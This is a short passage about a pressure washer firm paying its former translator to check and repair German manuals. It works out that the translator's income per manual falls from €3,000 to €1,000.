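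At the pressure washer firm, the person best able to check the German manual is the translator who used to write it. If the firm pays the translator the old rate of €50 an hour for the twelve hours of checking and eight hours of repairs, the translator earns €1,000 per manual instead of €3,000. The translator then needs three times as many manuals to earn the same income. The glossary stays with the firm's own staff, because they are the ones who can phone the dealer.
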